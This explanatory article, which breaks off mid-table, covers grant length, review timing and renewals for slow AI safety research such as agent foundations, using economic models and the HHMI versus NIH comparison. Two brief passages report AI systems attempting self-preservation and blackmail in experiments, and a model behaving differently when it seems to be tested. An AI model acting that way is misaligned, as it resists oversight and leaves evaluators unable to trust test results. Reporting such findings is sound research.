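# Grant length and the timing of reviews in long-horizon AI safety research

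## Grant cycles, renewals and reviews in AI safety research

Many researchers outside companies depend on grants, which provide a fixed sum for a fixed period, and they apply for more before the money runs out. In AI safety, a grant for a single project commonly lasts two years or less. Some of the research funded this way needs far longer before anyone can tell whether it is succeeding, and people in the field disagree about what funders should do in the meantime.

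### Quick results and slow ones

AI safety research asks how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides its technical work into assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, controlling them once they are running, and preparing society for the failures that happen anyway.

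Much AI safety research produces results within months. In red-teaming, for example, researchers try to make a current model misbehave, and they know almost at once whether they succeeded. The results also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues note that new tests of AI capabilities appear all the time, and that developers soon game them or models soon reach the top of the scale.

Agent foundations research moves at a different pace. It uses mathematics to study what it would mean for a highly capable agent, a system that makes plans and acts on them, to reason and pursue goals reliably. One of its problems is how to bet on the 50th digit of pi before calculating it. Standard probability theory doesn't help because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and so would already be certain of the digit, which follows from the definition of pi. A real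 reasoner with limited time has to give each possible digit something like a one in ten chance, and a theory has to explain why those odds are sensible and how they should change with more thought. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) credits Garrabrant and colleagues with an impressive 2016 model of such reasoning. Two years later, a theory of how to make decisions on that basis was still only a hope.

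In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes working days spent reading mathematics, thinking hard and trying to prove theorems. He plans no experiments because, he argues, the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet and existing models do not show the relevant behaviour. He compares his position with that of Alan Turing, who in Altair's view did not need experiments for his 1936 paper on what machines can compute. A reviewer who visits such a researcher after a year will find definitions and partial proofs, but no data or prototype to inspect.

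Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, is slow for a different reason. One such property is that a program can never send data out of a sealed environment. Advocates hope for the kind of quantitative assurance that industry already expects of jet engines and nuclear reactors. Bengio and colleagues judge that nobody can give strong assurance of this kind about the behavior of the most capable AI systems with present methods.

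In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about finding a theory of what neural networks learn and why, and they count rigorous foundations for AI safety among its goals. Yet they call present understanding "primitive" after decades of effort, and they expect the remaining work to require sustained effort from institutions as well as individuals. They also point to partial results that engineers already use, such as rules for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones. Slow research can produce useful results like these for reviewers to assess before the main work is finished, though they do not prove that the main effort will succeed.

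All three are examples of long-horizon research, meaning research whose value nobody can judge reliably until several years after it starts. A large testing project that runs for five years doesn't qualify if its staff can tell every month whether it is on course. *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy's 2025 invitation to apply for grants, notes in a footnote that fundamental work in any field often needs many years or even decades to yield techniques that people can apply.

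### The vocabulary of grants

Grant length is the period one award covers. A renewal is a further award for the same line of work, which the funder makes or refuses after a new assessment. Funding cadence is the combination of the length of each grant and the number of times the researcher must win renewal.

A funder can hold a mid-course review, an assessment during the grant, and then decide whether to continue, redirect or end the work. The review is external if the reviewers belong to neither the funder nor the funded group, so a check-in by the funder's own programme officer does not count. At a stage gate, which the funder plans from the start, it releases the next part of the money only if it decides to continue the work. In an ordinary mid-course review, funding continues by default unless the funder stops it.

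General support is money that an organisation may spend as it sees fit. Open Philanthropy offered it to existing research organisations in the same call that offered project grants. The funder evaluates the organisation, which then evaluates its own staff, so a mathematician there might go years without writing a grant application even if her director writes one every year.

### A three-year grant, month by month

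Suppose that a mathematician, Ruth, wants to spend some years on the problem of betting on unfinished calculations. The ambition is realistic: *My research agenda in agent foundations*, by *My research agenda in agent foundations*'s independent researcher

, likens the stage and scope of such work to starting a PhD. Ruth's dates below are invented.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| −4 | Ruth applies |
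| −2 | The funder says yes, and the paperwork begins |
| 0 | The money starts |
| 12 | First annual report: the funder reads it and decides nothing |
| 18 | Mid-course review by two outside mathematicians |
| 20 | Their verdict reaches Ruth |
| 24 | Second annual report |
| 27 | Ruth submits her renewal application |
| 32 | The funder decides |
| 36 | The money ends |
| 39 | If the answer was yes, the new money starts |

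A three-year grant is longer than usual. Open Philanthropy expected single projects to run for six months to two years. The funder, called Coefficient Giving since late 2025, gave the same range in a separate call that ran until February 2026. The two-month wait for a first decision matches Open Philanthropy's stated target.

No one judges the work itself until month 18, halfway through Ruth's grant. She has to apply for renewal by month 27, because her funder takes five months to decide and she wants four more to find a job if it turns her down. Suppose also that a finished proof needs six months of writing and peer review before a panel will give it much weight. Then she must have any result that could help her renewal by month 21, only a month after she hears from the reviewers. Their advice may improve her research, but it comes too late to change much of what the renewal panel will see.

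The funding gap at the end of the grant is awkward even after a success. Ruth can perhaps live on savings for three months, but an assistant on her grant probably cannot and may have left by the time the money arrives.

The same calculation applies to other grants. If a grant lasts *L* months and the next application is due *a* months before the end, the researcher has *L* − *a* months to work before applying. With Ruth's nine months of lead time, a seven-year grant gives her 75 months and a one-year grant gives her three. A faster funder helps a good deal, since a three-month lead time would allow nine months of work on the one-year grant. That is three-quarters of the grant, the same share Ruth had, but she had 27 months, and a hard proof depends on the number of months rather than the share.

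### Duration, frequency and consequence

A funder can decide separately how long a grant lasts, how often the work is reviewed, and what happens after an unfavorable review. People who complain about short grants or constant review often conflate the three.

| Seven years of support | Money promised for | When someone looks | If they dislike what they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven one-year grants | One year at a time | Every year | The next grant does not come |
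| One grant with yearly advice | Seven years | Every year | They tell the researcher, who may disagree |
| One grant with a stage gate | Three years, then four more | At the end of year three | The funder keeps the last four years' money |
| One grant, judged only at renewal | Seven years | Near the end | There is no second grant |

Reviewers assess the work equally often under one-year grants and under a seven-year grant with yearly advisory reviews, and they might write the same comments. But a researcher on one-year grants has to win six renewals to reach the end of year seven. If her chance is 90 per cent each time, and the decisions are independent, her chance of winning all six is about 53 per cent. On the seven-year grant, a bad report in year two leads to an uncomfortable conversation but doesn't end her funding.

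If an adviser will also sit on the renewal panel, the researcher has a reason to treat each suggestion as an instruction. Some funders try to reduce this pressure through failure tolerance, which means committing not to punish early failure when they decide on renewal. This commitment changes what researchers work on only if they believe it, and they have to decide whether to believe it years before the funder has a chance to keep its word.

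### The dispute over frequent judgement

Critics of frequent review argue that reviewers most easily see legible outputs, which are results, such as papers or benchmarks, that an outsider can recognise as progress without long study. Quick research produces plenty of them. *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay of December 2024, illustrates this with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows even when its overseers' instruments mislead them. She comes to understand the problem much better, but sees that she has no way to approach it and leaves for another subject. Bob spends his months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether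 or not those problems matter.

The distortion comes from many sensible decisions that all reward the same visible thing, so it can occur without anyone in the story making a mistake. Alice is right that she is stuck, and a funder who dropped her would have had good reason.

The timing of reviews can also affect research before any review takes place. Researchers who know when a funder will judge them tend to choose work that will be ready by then, which is called the anticipation effect. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, includes among its criteria whether an applicant's milestones and deliverables are achievable within the stated time. This criterion is reasonable for most projects, but an honest proposal in agent foundations may be unable to satisfy it. A wrongful stop occurs when a review ends a line of work that would have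 succeeded, because the review came too early or misread the signs. The researcher can at least complain about a wrongful stop, but when researchers never propose a slow project, the funder has no record of what it lost.

The essay cannot show how large this effect is in AI safety, since it relies on a story and contains no quantitative data. It concedes that the easy problems may turn out to be the right ones. One later reviewer went further and argued that much of what the essay condemns is a sound preference for problems on which people can make progress.

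Supporters of frequent judgement answer that slow research looks much the same whether it is succeeding or failing. After two years without a theorem, Ruth may be a year away from one or may never prove one. A funder that has promised her seven years pays for all seven either way, and another project goes unfunded. With an abandonment option, the funder could stop paying for work that looks unpromising and spend the money elsewhere. The option also makes odd ideas easier to fund, because a bad bet costs two years of salary instead of seven.

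Pure theory may need outside checks more than most work does. In a comment on Altair's essay, a reader from outside the field objects that the famous cases of mathematics that later proved useful are survivors, and that nobody remembers the far larger number of elegant theories that came to nothing. The reader adds that a theory of agency can be tested against both humans and current AI models, and questions why anyone should fund one that explains nothing about either. Another commenter replies that most experiments come to nothing too, and that Turing machines and information theory were valuable enough to justify many failures. That is a good argument for funding theory as a whole, but it gives a funder little help in deciding whether to support a particular theorist for another three years. Altair's premise that he can learn nothing from present models has also become harder to defend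 since he wrote. Bengio and colleagues report controlled experiments in which AI systems, under specific circumstances, attempted self-preservation and blackmail.

AI changes so quickly that a project can lose its premise while the grant is still running, which strengthens the case for frequent reviews. Bengio and colleagues recount a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI models, about Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model's output contained so many remarks about seeming to be in a test that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of its real alignment. A researcher three years into a project that assumed models behave the same way in and out of tests would by then have needed a new plan, and a funder who reviewed the project only at the end would have paid for the old one throughout.

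It is less clear whether fast progress also makes slow research a poor investment. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability that advanced AI arrives soon from the good that a given strategy would do if it did. Research that takes fifteen years to mature does little good if the decisive systems arrive in three, unless someone can use it unfinished. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post of April 2025, claims that future AI researchers could take up an incomplete agenda, and that without one people would have to rely more heavily on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The obvious objection is that, although an incomplete theory is better than none, the same money could have paid for monitoring systems that are already in use.

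If half-finished work has value, reviewers have a harder task, because they can no longer conclude that the money was wasted when a grant has produced no result after three years. Much of the disagreement is then about how well an informed outsider, reading Ruth's drafts in month 18, can tell whether a proof is progressing slowly or is stuck.

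## When to check on slow research: a worked model

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies, where an investor pays for work and sees only part of it. Their models are simple enough to work through with small numbers.

### Paying someone to try an untried method

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models a principal, who pays, and an agent, who does the work, over two periods. Each period ends in a visible success or failure. In each period the agent can use a known method, try a new one, or shirk, and the principal cannot see which.

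Everybody knows the known method's chance of success, *p*₁. Nobody knows the new method's chance, *p*₂, so people have to work with an average guess, E[*p*₂]. Manso assumes that the new method looks worse than the known one at first, and better once it has succeeded:

E[*p*₂] < *p*₁ < E[*p*₂ given a success]

An invented example shows why an agent might try the new method first. The known method works half the time. The new method has an even chance of being good. If it is good, it works nine times in ten, and if not, it never works, so its first trial has a 45 per cent chance of success. An agent who uses the known method twice can expect one success. An agent who starts with the new method, keeps it if it succeeds and switches to the known method if it fails can expect 0.45 + (0.45 × 0.9) + (0.55 × 0.5), or 1.13 successes. The new method is slightly less likely to succeed on the first trial,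 but the agent can use the result to choose a method for the second, and this gain outweighs the initial loss.

The principal now has to get the agent to follow this second plan, which Manso calls exploration. A bonus for success in the first period doesn't work, because the known method is more likely to earn it. Two successes in a row are better evidence of exploration, since an explorer achieves them 40.5 per cent of the time and an agent who sticks to the known method only 25 per cent. Manso's cheapest contract for exploration therefore rewards an early success only if a second one follows. After an early failure it still pays for a success in the second period, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to keep working.

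Under this contract, an agent who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails, although each has one success. The principal may even pay for an early failure if the new method is so unlikely to work that the failure is stronger evidence of exploration than two successes.

Manso's result about commitment bears most directly on how often to renew funding. Suppose the principal can offer only one-period contracts, like a series of one-year grants. Rewarding early success pushes the agent towards the known method, and rewarding early failure makes doing nothing attractive. Manso proves that exploration always costs the principal more under short contracts than under one long contract. If the agent finds the new method burdensome enough compared with the known one, no sequence of short contracts will get the agent to explore. For routine work, short contracts do just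 as well as long ones.

The threat of termination can still be useful because it discourages shirking, but it also makes the known method more tempting. Which effect matters more depends on whether the agent is more inclined to idleness or to caution. With a cautious agent, he concludes, the principal should sometimes continue after a failure even when stopping would save money. The principal should also tell the agent promptly, and without penalty, how the first period went, because an agent trying a new method needs to know when to return to the known one.

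The model fits some research better than other research. Manso's agent gets a clear result at the end of the first period, whereas Ruth, the mathematician with the three-year grant, has partial proofs that may or may not lead to a full one. Also, her main reward is a renewal of the grant rather than a payment. The next section covers an empirical test of Manso's idea in biomedicine.

### The price of a promise not to stop

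Manso begins with an agent the principal has already hired. *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013), a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed, examines which projects get funded in the first place.

In the model, an investor pays for the first stage of a project, sees how it turns out, and then decides whether to pay for the second. After a bad first stage, the second costs more than it is likely to return. Most investors would stop at that point, but a committed investor carries on, either to protect a reputation for loyalty or because its bureaucracy makes projects hard to close.

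In an invented project, the first stage costs $1M and the second costs $4M. The first stage has a one in five chance of going well. The finished project is worth $20M on average if it does and $0.5M if it doesn't. An investor who is free to stop pays the $4M only if the first stage goes well, and expects to gain 0.2 × ($20M − $4M) − $1M, or $2.2M. The founder would prefer an investor who commits to paying for both stages whatever happens, but such an investor would expect to lose $0.6M and so turns the project down.

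Suppose instead that the first stage reveals little, so the project is worth $6M after a good first stage and $4M after a bad one. The average value is still $4.4M, but the freedom to stop is worth nothing because the second stage breaks even after a bad first stage. Both investors now expect to lose $0.6M.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call a project more experimental if its first stage reveals more about its eventual value, with the average value held constant. They prove that more experimental projects are the ones that may find money only from an investor who can stop funding them partway. A long shot is risky, but it is not experimental in their sense if the first stage leaves its odds unchanged.

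Founders who fear being cut off will give a larger share of their company to an investor who commits to tolerating failure, and some would not start without one. But that investor gives up the option to stop early, and the most experimental projects cannot offer a large enough share to make up for it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf illustrate this with two doctoral programmes. Chicago has a reputation for dropping many students after their general exams, so it can take a chance on unconventional applicants. MIT graduates most of the students it admits, so it has reason to choose people who already look strong. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf do not claim that either policy produces better professors.

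A charitable funder has no shares to bargain over and can choose to make a loss. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that universities and governments fund much radical work this way. But a foundation with a fixed budget still has to give up other grants. With the figures above, $60M would fund 12 projects to the end, or start about 33 if the funder stopped every project that had a bad first stage. A funder that can start only 12 will probably want applicants with a track record.

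The price depends on how soon and how cheaply a funder can learn something. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) point out that cheaper experiments make the option to stop more valuable. Ruth has no cheap first experiment to offer. The funder's own money may also run out. Paying the whole grant at the start protects the researcher from that, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf observe in separate work on financing risk that it also makes the option to stop less valuable.

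It is also hard to know what would count as failure. Adner and Levinthal, in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that the decision to abandon a project becomes less clearly defined when exploration changes the choices available. If Ruth discovers in her second year that her original question made no sense and replaces it with a better one, she has missed her milestone and perhaps done the most useful work of the grant. Her funder could make the decision to stop much easier by holding her to the original question, but Adner and Levinthal warn that organisational fixes for this problem can leave discoveries underused.

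For long-horizon research, the two models conflict less than they first seem to. Being able to stop a grant early is useful only if the funder learns something in time to act on it. Stopping in year one would save nearly all of the money, but the funder would have almost no evidence for the decision. By year five it knows much more, but it has already spent most of the budget.

### Ten agendas and three policies

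Suppose a funder supports ten research agendas, each run by a small team that costs $1M a year for six years. Two would succeed if left alone and eight would fail, but nobody knows which. The funder can leave them all alone, review them once after two years, or review them once after four. The early reviewers stop half of the agendas that would have succeeded and 80 per cent of those that would have failed. The late reviewers also stop 80 per cent of the failures, but only 10 per cent of the successes. All these figures are invented, and the fractions in the table are averages over many such portfolios.

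| | No review | Review at year 2 | Review at year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual successes stopped | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Failures stopped | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Total cost | $60M | $30.4M | $46.8M |
| Expected successes | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Net value at $50M per success | $40M | $19.6M | $43.2M |

With the early review, 7.4 agendas stop early at a cost of $2M each and 2.6 run to completion at $6M each, for a total of $30.4M. With the late review, 6.6 stop early at $4M each and 3.4 run to completion at $6M each, for a total of $46.8M.

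The early reviewers are much better than chance. An agenda that survives their review has a 38 per cent chance of success, up from 20 per cent at the start. They save the funder $29.6M, but they do so by ending a line of work worth $50M.

The best policy depends on the value of a success. If that value is *V*, in millions of dollars, the net values are 2*V* − 60 with no review, *V* − 30.4 with the early review and 1.8*V* − 46.8 with the late one. All three policies lose money when *V* is below 26. The late review is best when *V* is between 26 and 66. Above 66, having no review is best, because the fifth of a success that the late review gives up is worth more than the $13.2M it saves. The early review beats the late one only when *V* is below 20.5, where both lose money.

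These results depend heavily on how often the early reviewers stop projects that would have succeeded. At $50M per success, the early review would be the best of the three if the reviewers still caught 80 per cent of the failures but stopped fewer than about 24 per cent of the eventual successes, instead of half.

The table also assumes that the funder doesn't spend the money a review saves. If the funder instead keeps starting new agendas of the same quality until it has spent $60M, it gets 2 successes with no review, about 1.97 with the early review and about 2.3 with the late one. The early review does almost as well as no review because it lets the funder start nearly twenty agendas instead of ten. That works only if another ten agendas of the same quality exist, and a small field may not have them. The example also gives a success the same value whenever it arrives, which a funder who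 expects advanced AI within six years would not accept.

### How reviews change the work

The table assumes that the funder receives the same ten agendas under every policy. It therefore leaves out the anticipation effect, which arises because real applicants know the review dates before they apply. The economic theory behind this effect goes back to a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. As Manso summarises it, an agent divides effort among several tasks, and the principal sees a measure of performance on each. Higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others, so paying for performance can be a mistake, especially when some tasks are easier to measure than others. A funder can count Ruth's papers much more easily than it can tell whether she has understood what is wrong with a definition, so if her renewal depends on papers, she has good reason to neglect the definition.

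If a success is worth $50M, the year-4 review is worth only $3.2M more than never stopping. But if the review date leads the leader of one of the two promising agendas to propose safer work instead, and that work passes the review but produces no success, the funder loses about $45M. A one-in-fourteen chance of this is enough to cancel the review's advantage.

Wrongful stops and anticipation effects are separate harms, and a funder may reduce one without reducing the other. Reviewers with more expertise would make fewer wrongful stops. But applicants would still avoid proposing the same projects unless they knew about that expertise and trusted it when they chose their topics. A later review reduces both harms, because researchers have longer to produce work and reviewers have more of it to read.

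Reviews also take up researchers' time. The $3.2M advantage, spread over ten teams, is $320,000 each, or a little under four months of a team's budget. A single review is unlikely to take that much time, but annual reapplications could if each one took the whole team a month.

However, early reviewers can give useful advice. A reader in year two might notice that someone proved the key lemma decades ago, or that a definition has a gap. At $50M per success, the early review is $23.6M behind the late one. It would make up the difference if its advice turned one of the surviving failures into a success in about every second portfolio. But the funder can give advice without the power to stop projects. It could send readers in year two, keep them off the renewal panel, and decide in year four. That would be close to Manso's combination of prompt feedback and tolerance for early failure.

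### Fixed dates or surprise inspections

A funder could also review its researchers without warning, as American restaurant inspectors do. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) compares unannounced and scheduled reviews for a regulator and a firm whose quality is either high or low. Effort makes high quality more likely, and the firm earns more when its reputation is better. The public learns the true quality only when the regulator inspects.

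If the regulator mainly wants effort, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment. A firm that knows the date can slack off after one inspection and smarten up before the next. In the model, the firm keeps working only if, at every moment,

E[*e*^(−(*r* + λ)*T*)] ≥ *q*

Here *T* is the time until the next inspection, *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts the future, λ is the speed at which quality changes, and *q* is a threshold that rises with the cost of effort. Put simply, the next inspection must never seem too far away. Suppose that *r* + λ is 0.5 a year and *q* is 0.4. Inspections on fixed dates then have to happen at least every 22 months, because the firm is most tempted to slack right after an inspection. Random inspections can happen every three years on average, because the next one could come at any time.

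If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed dates are better. It has little to learn the day after an inspection, so it should wait until it is uncertain enough to justify the cost of another. If it wants both, the best policy can start with a period without inspections, after which the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times.

Varas and colleagues find that fixed inspection dates are particularly useful when the people being inspected already care about quality and the information is valuable. These conditions seem to fit Ruth better than a restaurant. She probably doesn't need a surprise visit to make her think about her theorem, and her funder mostly wants to know whether she is making progress.

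But several of the model's assumptions fail for research. The regulator's inspection reveals quality perfectly, while the early reviewers in the ten-agenda example stop half of the work that would have succeeded. The firm's only hidden choice is how hard to work, but a researcher also chooses what to work on. A researcher who might be reviewed in any week has reason to always have something presentable, so random reviews could increase her effort but lead her to choose worse problems. The model also assumes that inspections don't burden the firm, but a mathematician could lose days explaining a half-written proof to reviewers.

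The regulator also commits in advance to a policy on when to inspect. If it oversees many firms, it can make random inspections credible by visiting a set fraction of them each period. A funder with ten grants would find it harder to show that its visits were random. A researcher who suspected that doubts about her work had prompted a visit would probably treat it as a warning.

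## Long and short grants in biomedicine: HHMI and the NIH

Manso also helped test his theory on working scientists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2011) compared biomedical researchers supported by two American funders. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of biomedical research, mostly pays for specific projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, employs scientists at their own universities and lets them choose what to study.

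Azoulay and colleagues begin with Mario Capecchi, who asked the NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. They funded the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He spent nearly all his effort on it anyway, within four years had strong evidence that it worked, and shared a 2007 Nobel Prize for the work. The reviewers who renewed his grant in 1984 told him they were glad he had ignored the advice. A short grant didn't stop Capecchi, but nobody knows how many scientists in his position followed their reviewers' advice. By his own account, he would have lost his NIH funding if the data had come too late.

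### The two funders in the 1990s

The R01 is the NIH's standard grant for a project that a scientist proposes. Azoulay and colleagues give its typical length as three years in one passage and three to five in another. In 2007 the grant paid an average of $225,000 a year towards direct research costs. NIH review panels wanted a good deal of preliminary evidence before supporting a project, and scientists heard little from the agency between applications. If a renewal application failed, the money stopped when the grant ended.

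HHMI gave assistant professors a first term of three years, associate professors five and full professors seven. About 70 per cent of the investigators in the study started with five years, and most won at least one renewal. For a review, an investigator chose five papers from the past five years, wrote a short plan for the next five, and defended them before a panel of eminent scientists from outside HHMI, who gave detailed comments. Investigators published about 29 papers on average in their first five years, so the limit of five kept the panel from judging them by the number they had published. If HHMI decided against renewal, it paid for two more years while the scientist looked for other money.

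HHMI ended 15.5 per cent of appointments at the first review and 28 per cent of the remaining ones at the second. Investigators believed that the first review was lenient, and Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that publishing more improved a scientist's chance of passing it. At the second review, each extra paper raised the chance by about 2.4 percentage points, and each paper among the most cited 1 per cent raised it by 5.3 points. These estimates come from only 71 scientists at the first review and 60 at the second, but they suggest that HHMI tolerated failure early on and that its investigators knew it.

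### Finding a fair comparison

Azoulay and colleagues compared the 73 HHMI investigators who were appointed from 1993 to 1995 and stayed in the programme with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. They had no list of HHMI's runners-up, and average NIH-funded scientists would make a poor comparison because HHMI picks people who are already doing very well. The prizes were small one-off grants, so the winners still needed NIH money to run a laboratory.

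The prize winners had strong publication records, but weaker ones than the HHMI investigators. Before appointment, HHMI investigators had published an average of 8.5 papers among the most cited 1 per cent for their year, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues dropped four HHMI investigators whose records no prize winner matched, and 45 prize winners whom HHMI would have been very unlikely to appoint. That left 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prize winners as controls.

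They then used propensity-score weighting, which gives more influence to the controls who most resemble the treated group. A statistical model estimates each scientist's chance of appointment, *p*, from facts such as earlier publications, NIH funding, gender and type of laboratory. To estimate the effect on the people HHMI actually appointed, each control gets a weight of

*p* / (1 − *p*)

A prize winner with a 50 per cent chance of appointment therefore counts four times as much as one with a 20 per cent chance. If the model includes everything that influenced both HHMI's choice and later success, the weighted controls show roughly how the HHMI investigators would have done without the appointment.

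The other method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. If one group's output triples and the other's doubles, the estimated effect is 50 per cent, however productive each group was at the start. This removes any permanent advantage, such as talent or diligence, that raises output by the same proportion every year. The method still assumes that both groups' output would have grown at the same rate without the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues doubted this for the unweighted groups, since HHMI investigators had been doing especially well just before their selection. Their preferred estimate combines the two methods by weighting the controls and then comparing changes over time.

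### Hits, flops and new subjects

The table shows how much more the HHMI investigators published in each category, with the paper's estimates converted to percentages.

| Papers | Levels, weighted | Changes, unweighted | Changes, weighted (preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 25% | 19% | 39% |
| Most cited quarter | 36% | 24% | 31% |
| Most cited 5% | 67% | 34% | 55% |
| Most cited 1% | 126% | 44% | 97% |
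| Least cited quarter | 17% | 21% | 17% |

All three methods give the largest effect for the most cited papers. The figure of 97 per cent is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 23 to 215 per cent. The unweighted figure of 44 per cent has an interval of roughly 8 to 92 per cent. For the least cited papers, none of the three estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero.

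Azoulay and colleagues also compared each scientist's papers with his or her earlier work, counting a paper as a flop if it ranked lower for citations than anything the scientist had published before appointment. HHMI investigators produced about 35 per cent more flops than the controls, which fits Manso's theory, since people who try untested methods should fail more often. But they also published more papers of every kind. In the weighted comparisons, flops were 31 to 37 per cent higher and total papers about 25 per cent higher, so flops per paper were less than 10 per cent higher, which is weaker evidence of risk-taking than the 35 per cent figure.

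Azoulay and colleagues measured changes of subject using the keywords that professional indexers attach to biomedical papers. Among HHMI investigators, 8.5 per cent of the keywords on later papers had already appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4 per cent among the controls. Some of this gap may exist because HHMI investigators published more, and extra papers bring extra keywords. A wider range of journals cited the HHMI work. Its keywords were also newer, but only by about four to eight months, compared with an average keyword age of 23 years, and the difference was statistically significant with only some of the methods used.

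For three years after appointment, the two groups published at almost the same rate, and the HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who judged the programme at year three would have seen no benefit. Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former investigators about this delay, and some said they had waited until their first renewal before branching out, so the prospect of a review made some people cautious even under a lenient funder.

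### How much of this comes from longer grants?

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that HHMI's incentives probably explain the results. But HHMI investigators had several advantages at once, and a longer term was perhaps the smallest, since HHMI's term was five years and an R01 lasts three to five. HHMI also offered more money, more freedom, better feedback, a gentler first review and a famous name.

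Money is the hardest of these to rule out. The HHMI group received an average of $4.3M from the NIH over their careers, compared with $5.2M for the controls, but they also had generous HHMI budgets. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that HHMI investigators published no more papers per dollar than the controls. They reply that good ideas may be so scarce that extra money buys few of them, which would make papers per dollar a poor measure of productivity.

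In separate work, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang provide better evidence on prestige. They looked at citations to papers that investigators had written before HHMI appointed them. If the HHMI name alone attracted citations, these papers should have gained many after the announcement, but they gained few. A famous employer can still help in other ways, such as by attracting the best students.

Freedom to switch methods could encourage exploration even if the grants were equally long. An appendix to the paper gives a simple model of this, which the earlier example of two research methods can illustrate. Under a two-period project grant, the scientist must choose one method and keep to it. She can expect 0.9 successes with the new method and 1 with the known method, so she chooses the known one. If the funder promises the same two periods of money but lets her switch after a failure, starting with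 the new method becomes the better plan.

The most detailed criticism comes from the research blog Nintil. Its review called the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and complained that nobody seemed to have looked for a flaw in the study, though more than 400 papers had cited it. Its main objection concerns selection. HHMI's judges looked closely at candidates' work and plans, whereas the statistical model used only career data, which explained a small part of who was appointed. The judges may have noticed signs of promise that publication counts don't capture.

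Nintil compares the problem to choosing fund managers after five good years, when the skilled and the lucky have similar records. If HHMI's judges could recognise skill, the investigators they chose would keep doing well, while many controls with equally good records would fall back to their usual level. The gap between the two groups would then widen even if HHMI's support had no effect.

Difference-in-differences removes only permanent advantages, so it cannot rule this out. The delay of several years is some evidence against the simplest version, in which HHMI picked people who were already pulling ahead of their peers. Azoulay and colleagues point out that universities nominated the candidates and had few places to fill, so adventurous scientists could not apply on their own. Nintil answers that universities would have nominated adventurous people anyway if they knew that HHMI liked them.

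Azoulay and colleagues chose weighting because the unweighted groups were on different paths, and they consider the unweighted estimate more vulnerable to existing trends. Nintil prefers the unweighted estimate, which it gives as 43 per cent, because it mistakenly attributes the opposite view to them. The unweighted estimate may be too low if HHMI selected people at an unusually good moment, and the weighted one may be too high if its most influential controls had been lucky. A true effect on top papers between the two estimates would still be large.

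Nintil also discusses the NIH Director's Pioneer Award, which supports a scientist for up to five years with few restrictions on what they study. One evaluation compared 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 with R01 holders, HHMI investigators and unsuccessful finalists, and asked 94 experts to rate their papers. The experts rated the Pioneers' work well above that of similar R01 holders, and HHMI investigators' work slightly above the Pioneers'. The same money spent on ordinary R01s would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most cases, more total citations. Nintil gives the usual length of an R01 as five years, so the Pioneers' advantage probably comes more from money, freedom or selection than from grant length. The unsuccessful finalists are also an imperfect comparison, because they had weaker records than the winners before the award.

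These results don't show that the same terms would help most scientists. Azoulay and colleagues say that their findings may not apply to less talented scientists, and that the quality of HHMI's feedback might fall if the programme grew, because it depends on the time of elite reviewers. The NIH must also spread its money across many institutions and defend its choices to Congress. Nintil also doubts whether such awards would work at a larger scale, but suspects that more scientists could benefit than the few hundred who then had them. A funder of AI safety theory would soon run short of qualified reviewers, since few people outside that small field can judge a half-finished proof.

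Nintil describes a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues that also supports stopping projects early. In the model, the best way to get breakthroughs is to start many projects and end those that show little promise. Like the ten-agenda example, the model leaves out the anticipation effect, and Nintil objects to it for that reason.

### Which grants the NIH renews

The HHMI comparison offers only indirect evidence about how NIH panels treat risky work. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) looked at renewals directly in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Their data cover 103,164 grant cycles (periods of funding between competitive reviews) between 1980 and 2015, from 63,101 R01s and close equivalents held by 37,222 investigators.

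About 45 per cent of NIH grant cycles led to another. The rate was 40.4 per cent after a first cycle and 51.5 per cent after later ones, so a new grant had about a one in five chance of lasting through two renewals, compared with about 61 per cent for an HHMI appointment in the earlier study. This comparison slightly overstates HHMI's advantage, since the NIH figures include people who never applied for renewal, and a laboratory that loses one R01 may have others. Even so, the two funders differed more in what happened at the end of a term than in its length.

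Azoulay and Greenblatt could not read the renewal proposals, so they inferred how risky each line of work was from the papers the grant had already produced. They used four measures because no single one captures every kind of risk. The table gives, for each measure, the difference in renewal rates between the riskiest and safest tenths of grant cycles.

| Measure | A grant scores high if | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth |
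|---|---|---|
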